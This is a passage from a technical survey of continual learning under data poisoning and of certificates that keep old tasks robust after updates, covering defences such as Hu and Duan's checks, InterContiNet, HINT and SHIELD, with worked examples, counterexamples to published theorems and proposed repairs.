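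The proof is also narrower than the claim in the paper's abstract that no defence succeeds once an adversary poisons a fixed proportion of tasks in this way. The attacker in the proof poisons every task. The argument extends to smaller proportions if the learner fixes its weights in advance, since an attacker who shifts a random 10% of tasks by Δ causes an expected error of about 0.1Δ. But a learner can also choose Hₜ after looking at the data, which lets it ignore the bad readings when, for example, 10% of all readings are wrong by 1,000.

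### Comparing two successive updates

When attacks are infrequent, the learner can look for poisoned tasks and discard them. A large change in the weights is the obvious warning sign, but it can occur either because a poisoned task pushed a good model away from the truth or because an honest task pulled a corrupted model back.

Hu and Duan's task-to-task check avoids the problem by combining the last two updates so that the influence of everything before them cancels. In general this requires several matrix products. For the running average, the score reduces to

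dₜ = |t(wₜ − wₜ₋₁) − (t − 2)(wₜ₋₁ − wₜ₋₂)| = |yₜ − yₜ₋₁|

which is the difference between the last two readings. Suppose the true value is 0 and earlier poison has left the estimate at 5 after nine tasks. Two honest readings of 0 then move it to 4.5 and 4.09. Both updates are large, but the score is |11 × (−0.409) − 9 × (−0.5)| = 0, so the check raises no alarm.

A high score shows that at least one of the last two tasks is suspicious but not which one, so the learner discards both updates and restores the weights it had before them.

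The theoretical threshold comes from Markov's inequality, which limits how often a non-negative quantity can far exceed its average. When both tasks are honest, dₜ² exceeds T/ε times its average with probability at most ε/T. Over all T tasks, the probability of any false alarm is then at most ε. (Here ε is a failure probability, not the size of a perturbation.) For the running average, the threshold is

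√(2σ²T/ε)

where σ² is the variance of the honest noise. With 1,000 tasks, ε = 0.05 and σ = 1, it equals 200, so an attacker can shift a reading by well over 100 standard deviations without raising an alarm. The threshold is this loose because it allows for honest noise of any shape. If the noise is known to be Gaussian, a threshold of about 5.7 gives the same protection against false alarms.

The loose threshold also explains the size of the guarantee. A single poisoned task that escapes detection can have a squared shift of order σ²T/ε, and each task has a weight of about 1/T in the final average. K such tasks can together cause a squared error of order

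(K · √(σ²T/ε) / T)² = K²σ²/(εT)

This is Hu and Duan's K²/(εT) bound, with the noise variance written out. It approaches zero slowly as T grows. With ten poisoned tasks, ε = 0.05 and σ = 1, the bound is 2 after 1,000 tasks and 0.02 after 100,000. Clean data alone would give about 0.001 and 0.00001. The bound also requires that a fixed share of the tasks carry information about every direction in which the weights can move.

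### A gap in the check

The score compares neighbouring tasks, so a shift they share cancels out. Suppose the attacker adds 1,000 to the first three of 1,000 readings. These three differ only by ordinary noise, so they pass the check. The fourth reading is unaltered and triggers an alarm, and the learner returns to the estimate it had after task 2, which is wrong by about 1,000. The later readings are also unaltered and agree with one another, but the final estimate is still wrong by about 2. A bigger initial shift would have left a larger error.

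This attack poisons only three tasks, so the theorem should cover it. The proof appears to miss this attack because it accounts for each poisoned task's effect on the score, but not for poison in the next task that cancels that effect. The learner could close this gap by also comparing each task with several earlier ones, or with a few trusted examples. The guarantee seems to hold when the poisoned tasks are far enough apart.

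### Making the weakest directions less sensitive

If every task may contain poison, discarding suspicious tasks could leave the learner with nothing to learn from. Hu and Duan instead redesign Hₜ for frequent, bounded, zero-mean noise. They assume that the tasks' inputs vary along the same directions, which lets the learner treat each direction separately.

Let gⱼ measure how much information the new task carries about direction j, and let 1 − cⱼ be the weight that the learner gives to the new task in that direction. Noise of variance v then adds

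(1 − cⱼ)² v / gⱼ

to the squared error. The factor multiplying v is the learner's sensitivity in direction j, and an attacker does best by spending the entire budget where it is highest. The defender responds by learning more cautiously in the most sensitive directions, until a group of them are equally sensitive. Hu and Duan call this group the protected set. The attacker then gains nothing by choosing one of these directions over another.

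Suppose there are two directions, with g₁ = 1 and g₂ = 4. The standard choice of Hₜ, a form of EWC suited to unpoisoned data, gives the new task a weight of about 1/t in both directions. The learner is then four times as sensitive in the first direction as in the second. To equalise the sensitivities, the new rule gives the new task twice as much weight in the second direction as in the first.

With the standard rule, the attack adds at most about M/(T·g_min) to the error, where g_min is the smallest gⱼ. With the new rule and m protected directions, the bound for these directions is about

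(M + mσ²) / (T · (Σⱼ fⱼ√gⱼ)²)

where fⱼ is the share of their remaining error that lies in direction j. This result assumes that the protected set and the shares settle down over time. For a fixed budget, both bounds shrink as 1/T, so the new rule improves the constant and leaves the rate unchanged.

The improvement also reduces the attack term by less than a factor of four. The error in every protected direction shrinks as 1/T only if √gⱼ in each direction is more than half of the weighted average Σfⱼ√gⱼ, so the squared average in the bound is less than 4g_min.

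### Experiments on image classifiers

Hu and Duan tested both defences on 100 tasks made from CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. They trained a small convolutional network from scratch on CIFAR-10. For CIFAR-100, they trained only a linear classifier on the 768 features that a pretrained vision transformer extracts from each image.

The infrequent attack poisoned 10 of the 100 tasks. The check flagged a task when its score was more than 2.5 times the average of the previous five, a rule of thumb used in place of the theoretical threshold. It caught every attack on both datasets. On CIFAR-100, accuracy with the check stayed close to that of an unattacked learner, while plain EWC and iCaRL learned more slowly. The attack barely showed in CIFAR-100 accuracy, so a defender watching only accuracy could have missed it.

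The CIFAR-100 attack was crude, however. It added 10 to every feature of every image in a poisoned task, which moves each feature vector by a distance of 277. A defender could probably have noticed this from the average of the features, without examining the updates. The attack also changed inputs, whereas the theorem covers only changes to labels. The results therefore show that the check can work in a case the theorem doesn't cover, but not that it can catch a careful attacker.

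In the frequent attack on CIFAR-100, the adversary could poison every task with zero-mean noise and had a budget of M = 2,000. That budget, spread over a task's 500 images, allows a typical change of length 2 per image. The redesigned Hₜ reduced the loss of accuracy and sped up learning. It also lowered the error faster than EWC did in simulations of an eight-dimensional linear problem with ten tasks.

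Replay did better than EWC under infrequent attacks and worse under frequent ones. For replay, Hu and Duan used a version of iCaRL with no penalty on weight changes, storing five images per class on CIFAR-100 and ten on CIFAR-10. When attacks are rare, most of the stored images are clean, and rehearsing them counteracts the poison. Hu and Duan attribute replay's worse performance under frequent attacks to the missing penalty, which leaves the weights free to change in response to the noise. Another possible explanation is that the memory fills with poisoned examples when every task may be poisoned. Repeating the frequent attack with a clean memory would show which explanation matters more. The attacker also designed different noise for iCaRL and EWC, so the two learners were not trained on the same data.

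The tasks were unusually easy for a continual learner. Hu and Duan shuffled all 50,000 training images before dividing them, so every task was a random sample of the same classes, and learning a new task was unlikely to make the model forget an old one. Using different classes in each task would be a harder test, because changes between tasks that were not caused by an attack would also raise the score.

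### How small can the error be?

The impossibility result rules out convergence to zero error but leaves open whether a learner can keep the error small. Robust statistics studies this question when a fixed share of the data is corrupt. Kamath (2024), in *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics*, explains that a single corrupt value can move an average by any amount but can barely move a median. For n readings with Gaussian noise of variance 1, the median's error is at most of order 1/√n plus the corrupt share. No estimator can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

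In the example of the running average, suppose the honest noise is Gaussian with variance 1 and there are very many tasks. If an attacker shifts 10% of the readings, the errors are:

| Shift | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.14 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.14 |

The median hardly helps against a small shift, which is difficult to distinguish from noise, but it stops the error from growing with the size of the shift. *Robustly Learning a Gaussian* (2017) bounds the median's error at about 1.25 times the corrupt share when that share is small.

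A learner can get much the same protection within Hu and Duan's family of methods by changing the loss. Their update rule allows any loss, although the proofs use squared error. With absolute error, the running estimate moves at most 1/Hₜ towards each new reading, however extreme the reading is. If Hₜ = t, the estimate gradually approaches the median of the readings. This calculation is an illustration, not a published result about continual learning, but it shows that the choice of loss can matter as much as the choice of Hₜ.

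*Near-Optimal Algorithms for Gaussians with Huber Contamination* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2023) is the closest match to Hu and Duan's linear model. It gives a fast algorithm for linear regression with Gaussian inputs when a small constant share of the examples is arbitrary. The algorithm's error is proportional to the noise level times the corrupt share, which is the best possible rate. The attacker may corrupt inputs as well as labels, whereas Hu and Duan's theorems cover only corrupted labels.

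These algorithms do not need to store all the data. *Streaming Algorithms for High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (2022) shows how to estimate a mean robustly in a single pass with little memory. Diakonikolas and colleagues also adapt their mean estimator to a stream, using memory that grows roughly in proportion to the number of dimensions, plus a term that depends on the fraction of data that is corrupted. A continual learner could therefore limit the damage without keeping every old example, at least in problems as simple as estimating a mean.

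In continual learning, an attacker may corrupt whole tasks instead of scattered examples. *A General Method for Robust Learning from Batches* (2020) studies this kind of attack on data that arrive in batches. A fraction of the batches are entirely adversarial, and the attacker may see the honest batches first. Large batches help the defender if the honest ones share a distribution. Suppose each task has 500 readings and the learner takes the median of the task averages. The noise in each average is 1/√500, or 0.045, so an attacker who controls 10% of the tasks can cause an error of at most about 0.006.

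### When zero error is still possible

Some frequent attacks do allow the error to vanish. d'Orsi, Novikov and Steurer (2020), in *Consistent regression when oblivious outliers overwhelm*, distinguish between attackers who can see the inputs and attackers who cannot. Against the first kind, the error can fall to zero only if the share of corrupt data does too. Against the second, linear regression can converge even if most of the labels are corrupt. The method uses the Huber loss, which is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones. If a share α of the labels have only small noise, the squared error with n examples and d weights is of order

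d / (α²n)

One version of the theorem requires noise that is independent and equally likely to be positive or negative. This noise can be any size, so it includes some of the frequent, unbounded, non-shifted attacks in the second row of Hu and Duan's table. A learner that uses the Huber loss can converge under these attacks if a fixed share of the tasks stays clean. The two results are compatible because the attacker in Hu and Duan's proof leaves no task clean.

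An attacker who watches the learner can adapt, and the noise is then no longer independent. Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, calculate how much harm such an attacker can do. Each new example is poisoned with a fixed probability, and the attacker chooses the poison after seeing everything the learner has done. To bound the long-run loss, they look for a function λ of the weights θ and a number b such that, whatever the attacker does,

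loss(θ) ≤ b + λ(θ) − E[λ(θ′)]

where θ′ is the next set of weights. Averaged over many steps, the λ terms cancel, so the average loss is at most b.

They computed such bounds for linear classifiers on pairs of classes from MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, with 1% to 5% of the data poisoned. None of the attacks they tried exceeded the bounds. In their general theorem, the attacker chooses the data on which the loss is measured, which could be data from an old task. In the image experiments, however, the loss was measured on the distribution the learner was training on.

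### Honest tasks that disagree

Most of these results assume that the honest data share one true answer. Hu and Duan's positive theorems also assume this, with a single linear model w* underlying every task. Real tasks may have different answers, which would make an unusual task harder to distinguish from a poisoned one.

Suppose 90% of the tasks have a true value of 0, and the data from the other 10% indicate a value of 10. The best single estimate for all tasks is their average, 1, if the unusual tasks are genuine, and 0 if they are poisoned. The data are the same in both cases, so every learner's estimate is off by at least 0.5 in one of them, no matter how many tasks there are or how much data each task has.

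This argument has a general version in federated learning, where many workers train a shared model on their own data and some may be malicious. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (2020) proves that an attacker can leave any algorithm with an error of at least order δζ², where δ is the malicious share of workers and ζ² measures how much the honest workers' gradients differ. The attacker can exploit these differences without sending anything abnormal, by copying one honest worker and so giving that worker's data too much weight. *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity* (2025) derives a lower bound from two problems that have different solutions but produce the same combined updates.

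The bucketing paper also shows how to avoid its own bound. If the model is large enough to fit every honest worker's data at once, the honest gradients all shrink to zero near the solution. Malicious updates then stand out, and training can converge despite them if there are few enough attackers. By analogy, a continual learner should be easier to defend if one set of weights can solve all its tasks. The analogy is imperfect because a federated server receives updates from all its workers in every round and can compare them, while a continual learner sees each task once.

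### From poisoned training to altered inputs

Hu and Duan measure error on clean inputs, but in their linear setting, their guarantee also has implications for evasion attacks. A linear model's sensitivity to small changes in every input coordinate depends on the sum of its absolute weights. As w converges to w*, this sum converges to the true model's sum. The learner therefore ends up exactly as robust as the true model, which may itself be vulnerable to these attacks.

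Poisoning does more harm if it leaves an error that never disappears. Suppose each of a model's 10,000 weights is wrong by 0.001. The error vector has length 0.1, so on clean inputs whose coordinates are independent with variance 1, the output is typically wrong by 0.1. But the absolute errors add up to 10, so if an attacker can change each coordinate by 8/255, the weight errors alone can move the output by a further 0.31. A defence against poisoning can therefore keep the clean error small and still leave an old task noticeably easier to attack.

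## Certificates that old tasks stay robust after an update

A certificate can show that an old task is safe from every allowed change, which an attack experiment cannot do. Researchers can already compute certificates against altered inputs for a network with fixed weights. Certifying a continual learner is harder because its weights will change after the old task's data are gone, so the certificate must cover weights that the learner has not yet reached.

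### Interval bound propagation

Most of these certificates rely on interval bound propagation (IBP), which Gowal and colleagues used in 2018 to train networks that resist altered inputs. IBP replaces a number in the network with a range of possible values, then works out the range of every later number, layer by layer. Consider a layer that computes Wx + b. If its inputs have midpoints μ and can vary by up to r on either side, its outputs have

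midpoint Wμ + b and radius |W|r

where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. Common activation functions such as ReLU, which turns negative values into zero, never decrease, so IBP simply applies them to both ends of each range.

Take a one-layer classifier with two inputs and two classes:

score of class 1 = 2x₁ + x₂

score of class 2 = x₁ + x₂

On the input (1, 1) the scores are 3 and 2, so the classifier picks class 1 by a margin of 1. If an attacker can change each coordinate by up to 0.1, the first score can change by at most 0.1 × (2 + 1) = 0.3 and the second by at most 0.2. Class 1 then scores at least 2.7 and class 2 at most 2.2, so the attacker cannot change the prediction.

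The certified margin is 0.5, but the real margin is x₁, which never falls below 0.9. IBP underestimates it by pairing the lowest score of class 1 with the highest score of class 2, although no single input produces both.

The same arithmetic works when the input is fixed and the weights vary. If each of the four weights can change by up to 0.1, each score on the input (1, 1) can change by up to 0.2. Class 1 then scores at least 2.8 and class 2 at most 2.2, so every classifier in this range gives the right answer. The permitted weights form a box with one dimension per weight. A learner whose weights stay inside this box cannot forget the example, whatever data it trains on.

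### Nested boxes of weights

*Continual Learning with Guarantees via Weight Interval Constraints* (Wołczyk, Piczak and colleagues, 2022) presents InterContiNet, a method built on this idea. After each task, InterContiNet surrounds the weights with a box in which IBP guarantees a chosen level of accuracy. It must then find the next task's weights and box inside the current box. Knoblauch and colleagues had proved that finding weights acceptable for all tasks is NP-hard in general. Boxes avoid this difficulty because finding the overlap of two boxes takes only a few comparisons per weight, but a box leaves out many acceptable weights.

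InterContiNet learns each task in two stages. It first trains the centre of the new box, using a formula that keeps the centre inside the old one:

w = w_old + tanh(μ) · r_old

The learner adjusts μ freely, but tanh(μ) lies between −1 and 1, so the weight w stays within the old radius r_old of the old centre w_old. In the second stage, the centre stays fixed, and the learner starts from the largest box that fits and shrinks it until the worst-case accuracy reaches a set fraction of the actual accuracy. In a run on FashionMNIST, a collection of clothing images, accuracy on the first task was 95.3%. With the fraction set to 95%, the guaranteed accuracy for the rest of training was 0.95 × 95.3%, or about 90.5%.

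The guarantee lasts because the boxes are nested, and the worst loss in a box cannot exceed the worst loss in any box that contains it. (The published theorem prints this inequality backwards, but the argument depends only on the correct version.) The bounds can be very pessimistic. Even with the fraction set to 5%, accuracy on the first task stayed above 90%.

Wołczyk and colleagues also note that their guarantee covers the training examples, not new ones. They had to leave out batch normalisation, a common layer that rescales activations using running averages, because later tasks would change those averages in ways the box does not cover.

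### Intervals on task embeddings

Training an interval for each of the millions of weights in a large network is difficult. *HINT* (Krukowski, Bielawska and colleagues, 2024) instead puts the intervals on a much shorter vector, the task embedding. A hypernetwork, a network that generates the weights of another network, turns the embedding into the weights of the image classifier. IBP carries the intervals from the embedding to the weights and then to the class scores.

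These are the average final accuracies of the two methods on clean inputs, in per cent, with joint training for comparison:

| Benchmark and scenario | InterContiNet | HINT | All data at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split MNIST, task-incremental | 98.9 | 99.8 | 99.7 |
| Split MNIST, domain-incremental | 77.8 | 79.3 | 99.0 |
| Split MNIST, class-incremental | 40.7 | 55.4 | 98.5 |
| Split CIFAR-10, task-incremental | 72.6 | 90.9 | 93.1 |
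| Split CIFAR-10, domain-incremental | 69.5 | 74.0 | 90.5 |
| Split CIFAR-10, class-incremental | 19.1 | 24.2 | 82.7 |
| Split CIFAR-100, task-incremental | 42.0 | 79.2 | – |

HINT's CIFAR networks used batch normalisation, which InterContiNet could not use, so moving the intervals may not explain the whole improvement. The guarantee also lowered InterContiNet's accuracy. In the task-incremental scenario on Split CIFAR-10, LwF, which has no guarantee, scored 93.0%.

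HINT is more accurate than InterContiNet, but its guarantee is weaker. InterContiNet's weights cannot leave their box, whereas each new task changes HINT's hypernetwork, so an old embedding interval no longer produces the same weights. A penalty reduces this change but does not prevent it. HINT's theorem on forgetting assumes that every old interval still gives correct answers under the final hypernetwork, which is most of what would have to be proved for a guarantee.

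For convolutional networks, HINT also replaces full IBP with a check of two settings, one with all weights at their lower ends and one with all at their upper ends. This check can miss errors at other settings within the ranges. Suppose a score is v · max(u, 0), with weight u between 1 and 2 and weight v between −2 and −1. Both checked settings give a score of −2, but u = 2 and v = −2 give −4.

If the task's identity is unknown, HINT can search for a single embedding in the overlap of all the tasks' intervals. On Split CIFAR-100, the network generated from that embedding was only about 15% accurate.

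### Updates that are safe for any new data

Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, separate the search for a safe region from the training method. Let φ(θ, x, y) measure how badly a model with weights θ does on an example, such as 0 for a correct answer and 1 for a mistake. An update method U is δ-safe for an old task if, for every new dataset D,

E[φ(θ + U(θ, D), x, y)] ≤ δ

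where the average is over the old task's data distribution. If the current model meets this limit, doing nothing is δ-safe, so a useful method must also leave room to learn.

They therefore look for a large region of weights in which every model meets the limit. Any training method becomes δ-safe if it ends by projecting the new weights onto this region. If the region is a box, with an interval for each weight, the projection moves any weight outside its interval to the nearest endpoint. With several tasks, the learner projects onto the intersection of their boxes. For example, if a weight can lie between 0 and 1 for task 1 and between 0.6 and 1.5 for task 2, it can lie between 0.6 and 1 for both.

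The guarantee holds whatever path training takes, because it depends only on the final weights. Methods that project only the first update lack this protection, as *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* showed. The guarantee also covers poisoned data, because the definition includes every possible new dataset. If the old task's data were clean when the learner computed the box, later poisoning cannot raise the expected error on that task above δ. This is compatible with Hu and Duan's impossibility result because a δ-safe method need not learn the new task correctly.

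An attacker can still poison a task so that its box is tiny. The intersection of the boxes then leaves later tasks almost no room to learn. Wołczyk and colleagues acknowledge that a malicious dataset could stop InterContiNet from learning altogether.

### Finding a useful region

The search aims for the largest box whose worst-case error stays below the limit. Size alone is a poor measure of how useful a box is for learning the next task, because the easiest way to enlarge a box is to widen the intervals of weights that barely affect the output. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues found that the most useful boxes appeared early in the search, so they save several boxes along the way and stop before the search converges.

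The choice of directions strongly affects accuracy on the second task. On class-incremental Split MNIST, a model confined to an ordinary box reached only 20% accuracy on that task. Fixing the 5% of weights most important to the first task raised this to 39%. Accuracy reached 73% when the learner could see some of the second task's data in advance and left free only the 17.5% of weights most important to that task. Results varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of 15 to 25 points.

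The learner also has only a finite sample of the old task. For each example, IBP gives one worst-case error that covers every model in the box, so a single statistical correction also covers them all. If errors lie between 0 and 1 and the sample has N examples, Hoeffding's inequality says that, with probability at least 1 − β, the true average exceeds the sample average by at most

√(ln(1/β) / 2N)

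For β = 0.05, this is 3.9 percentage points with 1,000 examples and 1.2 points with 10,000. The inequality holds only for examples that were not used to choose the box. The paper calls for held-out data, but its pseudocode uses the task's training data to choose the box. A strict certificate would therefore need a final check on fresh examples.

On two Split MNIST tasks, the whole procedure took 43 seconds, compared with 16 for ordinary training and 70 for InterContiNet. Its accuracy was competitive with that of EWC and LwF in most settings, but the certified accuracy was often well below the measured accuracy.

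The larger experiments certified only the last part of each model. For Split CIFAR-10, the learner trained a ResNet-18 on the first task, then froze everything except the final classifier. For text, it trained a linear classifier on the fixed outputs of language models. IBP's bounds loosen as they pass through more layers, so certifying a whole deep network would tend to give the early layers very narrow intervals and effectively freeze them.

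### A safe region can contain fragile models

The certificates in all of these experiments covered accuracy on unaltered inputs, not robust accuracy. They therefore limit forgetting but do not stop the gap between clean and robust accuracy from widening.

In the earlier two-weight classifier, a certificate for clean accuracy would limit the first weight to a range but leave the second unrestricted, so later training could move the decision boundary arbitrarily close to the old input. A search for the largest box would extend the box mainly along the second weight. Maximising the size of a region that protects only clean accuracy may therefore admit the updates that harm robustness most.

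The definition of a δ-safe update also works with robust accuracy if φ is set to 1 when any allowed perturbation makes the model err, and to 0 otherwise. Other certified methods use similar tools for different properties. *SafeAdapt* (2026) projects the weights of a reinforcement learning policy onto a certified box after every gradient step, so that the policy remains safe on its original task. *Robust Explanation Constraints for Neural Networks* (2022) uses intervals for inputs and weights, but certifies the stability of the gradient instead of the predicted class.

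### Separate weights from a shared hypernetwork

In *SHIELD* (June 2025, later in the Findings of CVPR 2026), Krukowski and colleagues certify robustness to altered inputs. Each task s has its own embedding eₛ, from which a hypernetwork H with weights Φ generates a separate set of classifier weights:

θₛ = H(eₛ; Φ)

The loss has three parts:

κ · (clean loss) + (1 − κ) · (worst-case loss) + β · (squared change in the weights generated for old tasks)

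The worst-case loss uses IBP's lower bound on the score for the correct class and its upper bound on the score for every other class. Training starts with κ = 1 and a perturbation size of zero. Over the first half of training, κ falls to 0.5 and the perturbation grows to its full size. The last part of the loss needs no old images, because the learner can regenerate the old weights from the stored embeddings and the previous hypernetwork.

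A variant called Interval MixUp trains on blends of two images. If λ is the first image's share of the blend, the perturbation size is |2λ − 1| · ε, so an even blend has no interval around it. Wide intervals around blended images would make the bounds too loose for training.

The table shows percentage accuracy under AutoAttack after training on all tasks. The first three columns of results are for the task-incremental scenario. In the last column, the model must infer which task each input belongs to.

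| Benchmark | Double Gradient Projection | SHIELD | With Interval MixUp | SHIELD, task inferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permuted MNIST | 81.6 | 80.9 | 80.1 | 79.8 |
| Rotated MNIST | 81.6 | 85.6 | 82.9 | 36.9 |
| Split CIFAR-100 | 36.6 | 60.9 | 63.1 | 15.2 |
| Split miniImageNet | 32.1 | 56.2 | 57.9 | 12.7 |

Interval training explains only part of SHIELD's large lead on the photographs. With κ fixed at 1, which removes the worst-case loss, the model still scored 56.6% on Split CIFAR-100, 20 points above Double Gradient Projection. The hypernetwork, the blended images and the different classifier may account for this difference. On Tiny-ImageNet, split into 40 tasks, an ordinary hypernetwork without interval training scored 46.4% under AutoAttack, compared with 51.8% for SHIELD.

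The hypernetwork is important for preventing forgetting. When Krukowski and colleagues replaced it with EWC but kept the interval training, clean accuracy on Split CIFAR-100 fell from 67.5% to 16.0%.

The accuracies under AutoAttack are not certificates, and they were measured with larger perturbations than the intervals used in training. On Split CIFAR-100, Krukowski and colleagues trained with ε = 0.005 (about 1.3/255) but ran AutoAttack with ε = 2/255. On Permuted MNIST, the attack's perturbations were nearly eight times as large as those used in training.

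SHIELD infers the task by running the network for every task and keeping the answer of the most confident one. On Split CIFAR-100, this reduced clean accuracy to 23.1%, so most of the loss in the last column occurs even without an attack. Certifying each network separately would not cover the choice among them, because an attacker could try to make the wrong network the most confident. The proof would also have to bound every network's confidence over all allowed inputs.

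### An error in the preservation theorem

*SHIELD* includes a theorem on when a later update preserves an old certificate. Let M be the certified margin on an old image x before the update, which is the lowest possible score of the correct class minus the highest possible score of any other class over all allowed perturbations. Let Δ(x) be the largest change that the update makes to any class's score on the unaltered image. According to the theorem, x remains certified if

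Δ(x) ≤ M/2

As in *STABLE*'s margin bound, the margin at the clean image can shrink by at most twice the change in scores, here 2Δ(x). But the proof also applies the limit 2Δ(x) to every perturbed version of the image, where the scores may change much more.

A classifier with a single weight θ is a counterexample to the theorem. It gives the correct class a score of 1 + θx and the other class a score of −θx. The old input is x = 0, the attacker can change it by 0.1, and training moves θ from 1 to 10.

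Before the update, the correct class scores at least 0.9 and the other class at most 0.1, so M = 0.8. At the clean input x = 0, the scores are 1 and 0 both before and after the update, so Δ(0) = 0 and the theorem's condition holds. But after the update, the correct class scores 0 and the other class scores 1 at x = −0.1. The update has moved the decision boundary from −0.5 to −0.05, which is well within the attacker's reach.

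The repair is to measure the change at every allowed input:

Δ_box(x) = max over ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε of ‖f(x′; θ_new) − f(x′; θ_old)‖∞

where f is the vector of class scores. If Δ_box(x) is less than M/2, the correct class still has the highest score at every allowed input. In the example, Δ_box is 9 × 0.1 = 0.9, which is greater than 0.4, so the repaired condition correctly fails. (The inequality must also be strict, since a change of exactly M/2 could produce a tie.)

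Even if the repaired condition holds, IBP may fail to prove that the new network is robust, because IBP's bounds may be looser for the new weights. Checking the condition also requires the old images, and a learner that still has them can rerun IBP on the updated network instead.

Krukowski and colleagues certified the updated network on test images from all earlier tasks. With Interval MixUp, certified accuracy stayed close to clean accuracy. These results do not depend on the theorem, but a network can be certified this way only after an update, and the certificate does not cover the next update.

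### What the 99% figure counts

Krukowski and colleagues also found that, after the final task, the theorem's original condition held for 97.7% of images on Permuted MNIST, 95.6% on Rotated MNIST and 99.0% on Split CIFAR-100.

These percentages include only images that IBP had certified when the model first learned their task. If IBP certified 60 of 100 test images, a figure of 99% would cover about 59 of those 60 and leave out the other 40. The condition does not guarantee robustness, so some images that meet it may no longer be certified.

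The same paper's figures for backward transfer, the average change in clean accuracy on old tasks, seem to contradict the 99%. On Split CIFAR-100, they are −0.34 for SHIELD and −0.41 for SHIELD with Interval MixUp. The same column lists −0.13 for Double Gradient Projection, which means a loss of 13 points. If SHIELD's figures are on the same scale, it lost 34 points without Interval MixUp and 41 with it.

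But SHIELD's figures must be in percentage points. With Interval MixUp, final clean accuracy averaged 67.45% over ten tasks. Even if the last task had scored 100%, the first nine would have averaged 63.8%, so a 41-point loss would mean their original accuracy averaged above 100%. Other SHIELD experiments list values such as −8.39, which cannot be fractions. So the loss was less than half a point, which is consistent with the 99%.

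Both measures track what later training does to clean images. Neither shows whether perturbed versions of those images have become easier to misclassify.

### Covering all permitted weights and inputs together

A full guarantee for an old example (x, y) would require

f_y(x′; θ) > f_j(x′; θ)

for every permitted set of weights θ, every input x′ within ε of x, and every wrong class j. The share of old examples that meet this requirement is a lower bound on robust accuracy after any permitted update, apart from sampling error. The learner could check it while it still had the old data, then discard the data and continue training inside the box.

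A method that certifies a box of weights already multiplies intervals of weights by intervals of activations from the second layer on. To cover altered inputs as well, it would only have to replace the exact input at the first layer with an interval, which the same arithmetic can handle.

The one-layer classifier at the start of this section shows the cost. Suppose each weight can move by γ and each input by 0.1:

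| What the certificate covers | Smallest margin | Largest permitted γ |
|---|---|---|
| Weights only | 1 − 4γ | 0.25 |
| Weights and inputs, exact calculation | 0.9 − 4γ | 0.225 |
| Weights and inputs, IBP | 0.5 − 4γ | 0.125 |

In this example, requiring robustness reduces the room for learning by a tenth, but certifying it with interval bound propagation (IBP) cuts that room in half. Most of the reduction comes from IBP's loose bounds.

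Depth makes this worse. Applying a linear layer with outputs (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and (x₁ − x₂)/√2 twice returns the original input, so ten such layers leave the range of possible inputs unchanged. But IBP multiplies the radius by √2 at every layer because it doesn't track how the two outputs depend on each other, so after ten layers its ranges are 32 times too wide. *Non-Singular Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021) bounds margins when inputs and weights change together, and the error in its bounds also grows with the size of the weight matrices. Keeping the weights small would tighten the bounds, but this may become harder as a network of fixed size has to fit more tasks.

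The intersection of the boxes also shrinks as tasks accumulate. For each weight, it can be no wider than the narrowest interval that any task allows. If the learner builds each new box around the current weights, the intersection always contains them, but it can shrink to that single point, and learning then stops. Requiring robustness makes every task's box smaller, so learning can stop after fewer tasks.

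A hypernetwork could avoid the intersection because each task has its own generated weights, but SHIELD would need a hard limit in place of its penalty. In one possible design, which follows from the definitions but is untested, the learner would finish task s and then compute a radius γₛ such that every set of weights within γₛ of θₛ is certified for all allowed inputs. During each later task, it would measure how far the weights generated for task s move and add this distance to a running total. The certificate would hold as long as the total stayed below γₛ, and the learner would need to store only one extra number per task. However, IBP might certify only a tiny γₛ for a deep network, so the hypernetwork could soon reach the limit and have to stop learning.
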